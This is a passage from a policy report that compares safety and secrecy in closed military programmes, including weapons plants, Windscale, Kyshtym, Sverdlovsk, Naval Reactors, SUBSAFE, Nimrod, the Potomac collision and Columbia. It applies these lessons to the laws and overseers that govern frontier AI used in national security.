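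Urgency explains the early damage better than the later damage. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the contamination partly on decades of putting weapons production ahead of health and the environment. That fits the 1940s, the expansion of the early 1950s and the demand for new warheads in the early 1980s, but it fits the late 1970s less well. Blaming urgency is also largely compatible with blaming weak oversight, because a large part of an outside regulator's job is to resist production managers who are in a hurry.

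The most interesting alternative explanation for the problems at weapons plants is that nobody knew better, in which case the lack of an overseer would hardly matter. Private companies were also dumping toxic waste in those years, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many of the plants' problems resembled those at ordinary industrial sites.

But Congress passed hazardous waste laws in 1976 and 1980, and after that ignorance was no excuse. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the department had gradually been made to acknowledge outside environmental regulators' authority over the clean-up of its plants only in the previous five years. The weapons plants thus learned of the danger at about the same time as private factories but resisted the rules for roughly ten years longer. Of all the damage, this delay can most confidently be blamed on self-regulation. Even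 in 1991 the department still regulated much of its own radioactive waste, and the study urged Congress to give that job to someone else.

The comparison suggests that self-regulation probably did not cause most of the contamination, but made the damage larger, longer-lasting and more expensive to repair. Secrecy does not always lead to this result, since the US Navy's reactors were also secret and have a much better record. In 1988, Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to advise on the weapons plants, but the board could not give them orders.

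### The Windscale fire

The Windscale reactors in north-west England made plutonium for British bombs. The state's Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactors and was responsible for their safety. On 10 October 1957, a fire broke out in the core of one reactor during a routine operation to release energy that had built up in its graphite. It burned for 16 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*.

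The main danger was radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer, especially in people exposed as children. Monitoring soon found it in local milk. The authorities banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres, and some three million litres were poured away. The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected strip of coast. The public therefore knew almost immediately that something serious had happened.

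People did not learn who was at fault. The Authority's chairman appointed a committee under Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British atomic bomb. It sat at Windscale for nine days and interviewed 37 people. It reported to the chairman on 26 October, just over two weeks after the fire, which is faster than most outside inquiries.

Members of Parliament worried about the inquiry's independence. According to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that he could think of nobody else who had Penney's knowledge and was not directly concerned with that part of the work. When an MP asked in November for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan was franker, saying in Hansard's report that all the real experts worked in one way or another for the Authority. The programme had hired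 almost everyone in Britain who could have checked it, and security clearances do not solve that problem.

In that statement Macmillan promised the country "the fullest possible information" and published what he called a less technical version of the report. According to the papers released in 1988, he told the Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and officials tried hard to recover every copy in circulation. The full report became public only in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government papers after thirty years.

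Macmillan's motive was diplomatic. Britain was negotiating to resume nuclear cooperation with the United States, and he thought the failings in the report could wreck the talks, according to the radiation expert Richard Wakeford, quoted by Davies (2017) in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Yet the Los Angeles Times reported that British officials had shared information from the inquiry with a visiting American atomic energy team. If so, Macmillan was presumably more worried about American politicians than American engineers, because the politicians could react only to what became public.

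In 1988 an energy minister told Parliament that the newly opened papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard 1988). He had a good case on the effects, because scientists had published detailed maps of the iodine in the late 1950s. His claim about the causes is harder to believe, because Macmillan is unlikely to have recalled every copy of a report that contained nothing new.

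The maps later made it possible to look for cancers. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) traced 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of the county. Five developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. With such small numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the usual rate to about one and a half times it. The study therefore cannot exclude a few extra cases, but there was no large local epidemic for the government to hide. Earlier calculations had predicted about eight extra cases in the affected areas of the county and perhaps 60 across Europe.

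Withholding the report probably did little harm to anyone's health, because the fire had already happened, the milk ban was public, and the Authority had the full report and could act on it. But it weakened accountability, because outsiders could not judge whether the Authority had fixed failings they had not been allowed to read about. Macmillan set up three more committees to improve the Authority's organisation and technical work, and when the leader of the opposition asked whether their reports would be published, Macmillan promised only to consider it.

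### Mayak and the Kyshtym explosion

Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals, after its cooling system failed. The blast released 20 million curies of radioactivity, of which 2 million spread beyond the site, according to *Consequences of the radiation accident at the Mayak production association in 1957* (Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues, 2017). The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

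The ministry that built the Soviet bomb ran Mayak, and no outside body had any say over it. A report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes substandard construction and prisoners who did much of the work, including highly technical procedures.

The plant had been harming its neighbours for years before the explosion by discharging liquid waste into the Techa River, which people downstream used for drinking and cooking. About 95 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. The waste reached about 30,000 people, and *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an analysis that attributed 40 percent of 50 recorded leukaemia deaths among them to radiation.

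Secrecy caused some of this harm directly. If villagers had known what was in the river, they could have looked for other water. Secrecy also made the discharges easier to start, because an engineer proposing them did not have to persuade anyone outside the programme.

After the explosion, the local press speculated that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights. According to the Environment & Society Portal, officials then made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops, and emptied and demolished more than 20 villages without explaining why. More than 11,000 people had to leave. The state could evidently protect people without telling them the reason, but it did so slowly. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* reports that the state cleared the worst-hit villages within ten days, by which time residents had received external doses of 650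 to 1,300 milligrays. The upper end of that range is about enough to cause radiation sickness. Clearing other villages, where doses were lower, took up to 250 days. An open programme might have moved faster, but there is no way to know, so the case that secrecy caused harm is weaker for the explosion than for the river.

The Kyshtym explosion stayed officially secret for almost 32 years. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described it in the West in the 1970s and blamed nuclear waste. A CIA file that became public in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who spoke of hundreds of deaths. But many American specialists did not believe Medvedev. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Soran and Stillman accepted that an area was contaminated but completely rejected a waste accident as the cause. Records that emerged after the Soviet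 Union collapsed showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, as the blog post *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts.

The weapons experts knew more about the technology than Medvedev did, but they were still wrong. Perhaps they found it hard to believe that a waste tank could explode because none of their own had. The mistake mattered because the United States also kept hot liquid waste in tanks, and its engineers went three decades without a Soviet accident report to learn from. Investigators later identified a danger of explosions in the tanks at Savannah River, a weapons plant in South Carolina.

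The Soviet government finally confirmed the accident in June 1989, during a local debate over a proposed nuclear power station. Deseret News reported that the official news agency, Tass, put the release at around 2 million curies, which was only the tenth of the total that had left the site. Tass also said there had been no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Soviet specialists then prepared a report, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated.

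### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, was at the southern end of the city. A 1972 treaty had banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors, so the army alone judged whether the work was safe, and it had a strong reason to prevent outside inspection. Officials blamed the deaths on meat from infected animals. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals printed this explanation as fact in 1980, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

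In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented the official account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for access for years, and several colleagues at first found it plausible, though they thought it needed more evidence. Because they could speak only to people who repeated the official account, their independence did little to help them test it.

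Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A few weeks earlier President Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. The KGB had taken records of the outbreak. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the researchers rebuilt them from a list of the dead drawn up to compensate families, interviews with relatives and survivors, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and names on gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims.

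They then mapped where each of 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages. Archived weather data from the local airport showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of Monday 2 April and seldom did so for the rest of the month. Five of the dead lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began that Monday. The first person fell ill two days later.

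Tainted meat could not have produced this pattern, because the cases it caused would not have fallen in a straight line downwind. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They could not establish what the facility was doing or how the spores got out. According to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours.

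Secrecy almost certainly made this outbreak deadlier. Antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax before symptoms appear but much less well afterwards. Nobody on Meselson and colleagues' list was recorded as ill before 4 April, so a warning on 3 April would have reached the victims while they could still be treated. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed part of the city outside the military compounds, few enough to treat in a day or two. This argument assumes that somebody at Compound 19 knew about the leak. Officials there later denied this, but if the filter story is right, they probably did know.

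The false explanation may have done further harm. Doctors had confirmed anthrax by 11 April, and at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after that date. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which makes sense if families have shared contaminated meat. But 18 of the patients worked at one ceramics factory downwind, and their coworkers were at greater risk than their wives and children. A doctor who knew about the airborne release would have treated the factory's workers first. The authorities also burned uninspected meat and shot stray dogs. From mid-April they offered vaccination to healthy adults across the district, which would have been an odd response to a few contaminated carcasses, so somebody may have suspected more than the authorities told the public.

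### Democratic and Soviet secrecy

Democracies were not much quicker than the Soviet Union to open their files. Britain released the Penney report after 30 years, and its free press and elected parliament did not get it published any earlier than the archive rule required. A full accounting of the American weapons plants began only after about 40 years. The Soviet Union took almost 32 years to admit the Kyshtym explosion, but the truth about Sverdlovsk came out in 13 to 15.

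They did make it harder to hide an accident. Macmillan could conceal who was to blame for the fire, but he could not have demolished 20 villages without explanation. He had to face questions in Parliament within three weeks. A committee set up by the Medical Research Council, a body outside the Authority, examined the measures to protect the public, and the government published its comments. So people in Cumbria could stop drinking the milk, whereas people on the Techa had drunk from the river without knowing what was in it. This is the most important difference because it determined how much of the harm came from the secrecy itself.

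Some of the contrast has other causes. The Soviet plant was built in haste with forced labour and released far more contamination, so it would probably have hurt more people even under an honest ministry. The American plants also show that democracy does not guarantee disclosure. They released contaminants into nearby areas for decades without telling the residents, and no single major accident forced the government to explain itself.

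In the United States, police officers and Congress's own analysts used existing powers to expose much of what had happened in the secret programmes. Exposing the Soviet cases took an exile, foreign scientists and the collapse of the state. A country with independent institutions can investigate its own closed programmes, although both democracies took a very long time to do so.

The programmes also left different amounts of evidence. To study Windscale, McNally and colleagues could use public birth records, national cancer registers and scientists' maps of the iodine, published within a few years of the fire. Meselson and colleagues had to read names off gravestones. At the American weapons plants, nobody had properly recorded what went into the ground, so researchers may never find out whether the neighbours were harmed.

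## Closed military programmes with good and bad safety records

The best evidence that safety does not need publicity comes from the US Navy, which has run nuclear reactors in its ships since 1955. The designs are secret, no civilian regulator licenses the reactors, and the Navy has never reported a reactor accident. Its programme for keeping submarines watertight has an almost equally good record. Two other military operations with little outside scrutiny, Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft and the US Army's helicopters around Washington, did much worse. But NASA, one of the most public government agencies, lost two space shuttles. Publicity mattered less than whether somebody with no stake in the schedule could say no, and whether people had to show that something was safe before going ahead or dangerous before stopping.

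### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the Navy's reactor programme and ran it for more than thirty years. His office, Naval Reactors, belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department and controls the reactors from design to disposal. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), its director serves for eight years, while most senior Navy officers change jobs after two or three, and also holds a senior post in the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. A fleet commander cannot order the director to relax a reactor rule to get a submarine to sea sooner. Because the term is so long, a director who approves a shortcut may well still be in the job when it fails.

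*Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes the checks at the programme's laboratories and training reactors on land. Workers follow written procedures word for word, and radiation technicians must stop anyone whose way of working could cause a fault. Contractors run the sites, but each site has a government representative who reports straight to the director. At least one of the representative's assistants audits radiation controls full time. Headquarters also sends its own inspectors.

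Naval Reactors counts anything that someone could have done better as a "deficiency", and its director reviews the more serious ones, called incidents. As the work improved, the office widened the definition of an incident to include ever smaller faults, so that the reports would stay useful. Its managers therefore keep hearing about problems, whereas Chinese officials who faced "death ceilings" had every reason to keep their numbers down. Because the definition has changed, nobody can judge the programme by its incident count over the years, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

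Naval Reactors limited its workers' radiation dose to 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before that became the binding federal limit, and nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The average dose at the land sites in 2025 was 0.005 rem, about a sixtieth of what the average American gets from natural sources in a year.

These are the programme's own figures, but outsiders have checked some of them. GAO spent 14 months on the land sites and concluded in 1991 that the laboratories measured doses accurately, and that doses were lower than at commercial nuclear plants or other Energy Department sites. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbours got results consistent with the Navy's. Naval Reactors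 keeps its designs secret, but it publishes its doses and has published environmental reports since the 1960s, so it is much less closed than the weapons plants were. The programme has also left contamination. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM* (2026) puts the cost of cleaning up four sites at $6.5 billion, which is small compared with the cost for the weapons plants.

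Foreign governments also have leverage over the Navy, even without access to its files. American nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and any of those governments can turn them away. A bad accident in one harbour could close many other ports to these ships.

Technology alone does not explain the American programme's safety record. The Soviet navy ran the same general type of reactor in deeper secrecy and had several fatal accidents. Sailors on the submarine K-19 died of radiation sickness after its reactor lost cooling in 1961, and an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten people in 1985. The American programme shows that a closed programme can be safe, but it was picked out for study because it succeeded.

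### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank off New England on 10 April 1963, during a deep dive after a refit, and all 129 people on board died. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room and that the flooding had led to a reactor shutdown, leaving the boat without the power to climb. Before the end of the year the Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of the hull and the systems that bring a flooding boat back to the surface.

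SUBSAFE divides authority among a programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority, which sets the requirements, and a safety office, which audits the work. The programme manager may choose among options that the technical authority accepts, but may not waive a requirement to save time. Sullivan (2003), whose command held the technical authority, explained this system to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

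Each certified part also needs "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for a record of a measurement, test or inspection that someone else can verify. If a shipyard replaces a seawater valve two days before a submarine is due to leave and then loses the X-ray of the weld, the valve is uncertified, even if the weld looks perfect and the welder has thirty years' experience. The yard must test the valve again, replace it, or ask the technical authority for a formal exception, and the submarine may sail late. Auditors check each boat's records before its sea trials and also inspect the shipyards and suppliers.

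Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the earlier losses include small and primitive boats. But better hulls alone are unlikely to explain why no certified submarine has sunk in six decades.

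### How much a clean record proves

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The Navy's latest total is more than 7,700 reactor-years, according to a notice in *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, an article in the Texas newspaper The Canadian Record.

Suppose that accidents happen at some constant rate r per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5 percent. Then rN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on r is about 3/N. (Statisticians call this the rule of three.)

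For the Navy, 3/7,700 is about 0.0004, or one accident in 2,600 reactor-years. The programme operates 97 reactors, so its record is compatible with a true rate of one accident every 26 years across the fleet.

The Navy's true accident rate may be far lower, but the absence of accidents cannot show it. American commercial power stations, which work under a public regulator, have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one major accident, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have had about one and a half accidents by now on average, with about a one in five chance of having none. The Navy's record is therefore only weak evidence that its reactors are safer than civilian ones.

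The calculation also pools 273 reactors of different designs over seventy years. When the Navy sends a new design to sea, that design has no operating record, so confidence in it has to come from engineering and its similarity to older reactors. The record also excludes the loss of the submarine Thresher, because the Navy would not call anything its reactor did a reactor accident.

Routine measurements and minor faults are better evidence of safety. Naval Reactors measures thousands of radiation doses a year and investigates trivial faults, so it would probably notice its work getting worse long before a reactor melted down.

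### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer who later became a judge, led the government's independent review of the crash. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explains that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe and that the enemy was not involved.

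The Nimrod did have a safety case, a document in which an operator argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up in 2004 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The Independent reported Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE had deliberately kept the scale of the hazard from the ministry, offering only vague advice that "further work" was needed. He also blamed the ministry for letting business priorities crowd out airworthiness.

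Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for thirty years, which is the 3/N mistake. Those years of safe flying were also weak evidence because the aircraft was now worn and flying harder missions. In his 2013 speech *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave listed heavier use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, growing maintenance problems, and repeated extensions of its retirement date, all during budget cuts.

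The Nimrod team produced plenty of documents, as SUBSAFE does. But SUBSAFE does not certify a submarine part without evidence, whereas the Nimrod kept flying with unresolved hazards, and the independent adviser did not stop it.

Haddon-Cave's review, published in October 2009, made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The next year the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the safety rules for military flying and checks that the services follow them. It is part of the ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. This gives it far better access than any outsider has, and the power to compel action, which the Nimrod's adviser lacked, though its independence still depends on the minister. Accidents as deadly as the Nimrod's are too rare to show whether the authority has worked.

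### The Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed close to one runway's approach path.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that the danger had been visible for years. According to its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 15,000 times in total. Many of these encounters were legal, since pilots in that airspace often kept apart by eye. But a helicopter on the river routes came within 500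 feet of an aeroplane more than five times a month on average. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that 49 percent of the helicopters on the route in question had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

The Army's own safety systems contained no near misses there, so an inspector who looked at its files in 2024 would have seen no sign of a problem. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, and pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Fear does not seem to be the reason, because investigators found that people felt able to raise concerns. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could give only half his time to flying.

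The investigators gave most of the blame to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency that works largely in the open. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route, but managers had resisted. The collision is therefore evidence that data do little good if the people who could act on them never see them, but poor evidence that military secrecy kills people. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. The Army never learned this about its own helicopters, though its representative told the inquiry that the information would have been valuable.

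The military exemption mattered less to the accident than many people assumed. Most aircraft near Washington must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, but the rules let the Army switch it off for sensitive missions. The helicopter's crew had left it on that night, but wrong settings stopped it from transmitting. A working broadcast would not have helped, because the airliner had no equipment to receive it and the controller could already see the helicopter by other means. The exemption may do more harm between accidents, because investigators who look into an airliner's alarm months later struggle to identify a helicopter that was not broadcasting, and so cannot tell who operated it.

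The NTSB had excellent access and independence but no power to enforce its recommendations. It had argued since 2008 for equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024, twelve weeks before the collision, the FAA responded to one of its recommendations by saying that the existing rules were adequate.

### Columbia

NASA launches its rockets on live television, answers to Congress in public and has a permanent press corps. On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

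Publicity did not prevent the loss of Columbia, although reporters knew about the foam strike while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers treated the strike as a press matter, and a flight director told the crew about it mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing, but learned that they would need a "mandatory" reason, which they could not supply without the photographs. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. These details come from the accident board's report, in chapters that the Department of Energy also published. NASA's engineers had to show that the wing was damaged, whereas on a submarine the shipyard would have had to show that the part was sound.

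The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists warnings from outside reviewers (the GAO in 1990, an assessment team in 1999 and a task force in 2002) that NASA's safety staff were not truly independent. Much of the staff's funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check, and NASA did not change this. NASA received a great deal of scrutiny, but nobody outside the programme could stop a launch.

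The shuttle's past success made matters worse. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger exploded in 1986, but that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. The 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia were still compatible with a rate as high as one in 29. Over its first 113 flights, the shuttle lost two crews, or about one every 57 flights.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and the submarine safety programme SUBSAFE, and recommended an independent technical authority with control over requirements and waivers, much like the Navy's. NASA had already been studying what it could learn from SUBSAFE, and published its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on the subject six weeks before Columbia was lost.

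Naval Reactors had also learned from NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that by 2003 Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its people. It could do so because a public commission had investigated the accident and published its findings.

### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

The Navy could do without much publicity partly because its technology is stable. It has used pressurised-water reactors since the 1950s, so engineers can apply what they learn from a fault on one ship to the next. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, and an agency that retrains a model on secret data creates another version with no operating record of its own. Heavy use can make up for a short time in service where failures are common and visible. If a model handles ten million requests without a certain kind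 of error, the 3/N rule puts the rate of that error below about one in three million. But this estimate holds only if future requests resemble past ones and somebody would have noticed the error. Both conditions may fail when a model is first deployed in a new war.

Reactors and submarines also give clear signals when something goes wrong. A dosimeter records a dose whether or not anyone suspects a leak, and water in an engine room is easy to see. A language model's summary of an intercepted phone call is just as fluent when the model has misread the call. An analyst can find the error only by checking another source, and in intelligence work there may not be one. Errors are easier to detect in some military uses of AI, since a drone that misses its target leaves evidence.

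Independent authority for safety officials is the condition that governments could most easily copy. A defence department could give an AI safety office its own budget, a director with an eight-year term, and rules that no programme manager can waive. The White House has instead chosen to rely on the chain of command, which lets the people who want a system in service also judge whether it is ready.

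Even a well-insulated office would need standards to enforce. SUBSAFE engineers know what pressure a pipe joint must survive and how to test one. Nobody can yet specify as firmly how a general-purpose model should behave in situations its makers did not foresee, so an AI office with Rickover's powers would often have to decide without the kind of evidence that made his refusals hard to dispute.

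## Finding which laws and overseers reach an AI programme

One office in the US Navy has authority over the Navy's reactors from design to disposal, but no government has an equivalent office for AI. To find out which duties apply to an AI programme, an inspector has to ask who built the model, who runs it, and on what kind of computer system. The duties can therefore change even when the model stays the same.

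Duties backed by penalties fall mostly on the companies that build models. These duties weaken when a model moves to a classified network, where the executive branch writes the main rules and a new president can replace them by signing new ones.

### One model in four settings

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model called Heron, using 2 × 10^26 computing operations, and sells it to the public. Heron exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, so the law applies. The computing figure is the first thing to check, though often only the company knows it. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, the company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general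 can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05 percent of this company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. If the company offers Heron in Europe, the EU's AI Act also applies. Heron's training used far more than the 10^25 operations at which that law presumes a "systemic risk", so the company must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can impose fines. The two state laws mainly require disclosure and set no level of safety that Heron must reach.

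If the Pentagon installed Heron on a classified network to analyse intercepted messages, the EU's AI Act would not apply to that use, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whatever kind of organisation uses the system, so it would also cover a contractor running Heron for a European army. It would no longer apply if an army lent its copy to the police for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily. The Act still applies to the version on public sale.

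The Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Critics can therefore cite these conditions when challenging an intelligence service's use of AI, but not an army's.

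California's law still binds the company, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the company lost control of Heron on a secret network and someone was hurt, it would normally have to report the incident. But the company might never hear about it, and staff who did could not pass classified details to state officials without clearances.

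The White House budget office, OMB, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI in a memorandum called M-25-21. Agencies must list their AI uses, publish compliance plans and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose decisions have serious consequences for people. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, a category that includes systems that handle classified information but not routine payroll or personnel systems. If the Pentagon used Heron to answer soldiers' questions about their pay, M-25-21 would apply. When an agency claims the exemption, an overseer should ask which part of the definition the system meets and who decided that it did.

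OMB has also issued guidance on buying AI. GAO found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Pentagon, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

The company's contract may restrict the Pentagon more than any of these laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic's usage policy became a test of this in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A usage policy is a weak safeguard if the customer can punish the company for insisting on it, but Anthropic's was the only document that ruled out those two uses in advance.

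If the company keeps Heron for its own staff, the EU's AI Act mostly does not apply, because nobody has placed the model on the market, but California's SB 53 does. It requires a large developer to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. The developer must also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders do not see them. Even so, state officials will learn more about the company's private use of Heron than about the Pentagon's use of it.

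In the last setting, an agency trains a model like Heron itself. SB 53 does not apply, because it covers only developers outside government. The EU exclusion covers a European defence ministry's own model as well as a contractor's. If the model runs on a national security system, M-25-21 does not apply. There is no vendor with a usage policy, and nobody outside the agency knows how the model was built. An energy or weather agency that trained a model for unclassified work would still have to follow M-25-21.

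| Setting | Main duties in the United States and EU | Who outside the programme can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public | SB 53; the RAISE Act from January 2027; the EU's AI Act if sold there | State officials, the European Commission, anyone who buys access |
| Used by an agency on a classified network | Presidential and Pentagon policy; the contract; what remains of SB 53 | Cleared congressional staff, inspectors general, to some extent the vendor |
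| Kept inside the company | SB 53's risk summaries and incident reports | California's emergency office and attorney general |
| Trained by an agency for national security work | Presidential and agency policy; privacy and surveillance law | Cleared congressional staff, inspectors general |

Testing by government experts could add a check in the first and third settings, but under Executive Order 14409 companies choose whether to submit their models.

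### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, was the main policy for AI in American national security systems until June 2026. With it, the White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contained rules that agencies could apply to particular uses.

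The framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as making the final decision on someone's immigration status or removing humans from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Uses classed as "high-impact" needed safeguards. The legal information service DataGuidance lists a risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training and human oversight. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact uses every year and set up an AI governance board.

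An agency could waive the safeguards, but its chief AI officer had to do so in writing and review the waiver at least once a year (Breaking Defense, 2024). Operators had to learn to watch for the machine's errors, and could report problems through channels that protected whistleblowers.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, rescinding the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It directs agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, adapt commercial ones, and ensure AI is reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 keeps the 2024 memorandum's language on human accountability but drops the layers of review before deployment.

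NSPM-11 still prohibits three uses: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and conducting unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since the law already forbade it. The 2024 list was more useful to inspectors because it banned specific acts that might otherwise have been legal, and they could check whether an agency was doing them.

NSPM-11 also has waivers, but these let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, while the 2024 waivers excused it from a safety practice. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who still needs such a company may grant an exception for up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline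 Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable from a commander's point of view, because a supplier should not be able to switch off tools in the middle of a battle. But if the makers of Heron discovered a dangerous flaw in it, they could no longer withdraw or repair the military copy without first warning the Pentagon and getting its approval.

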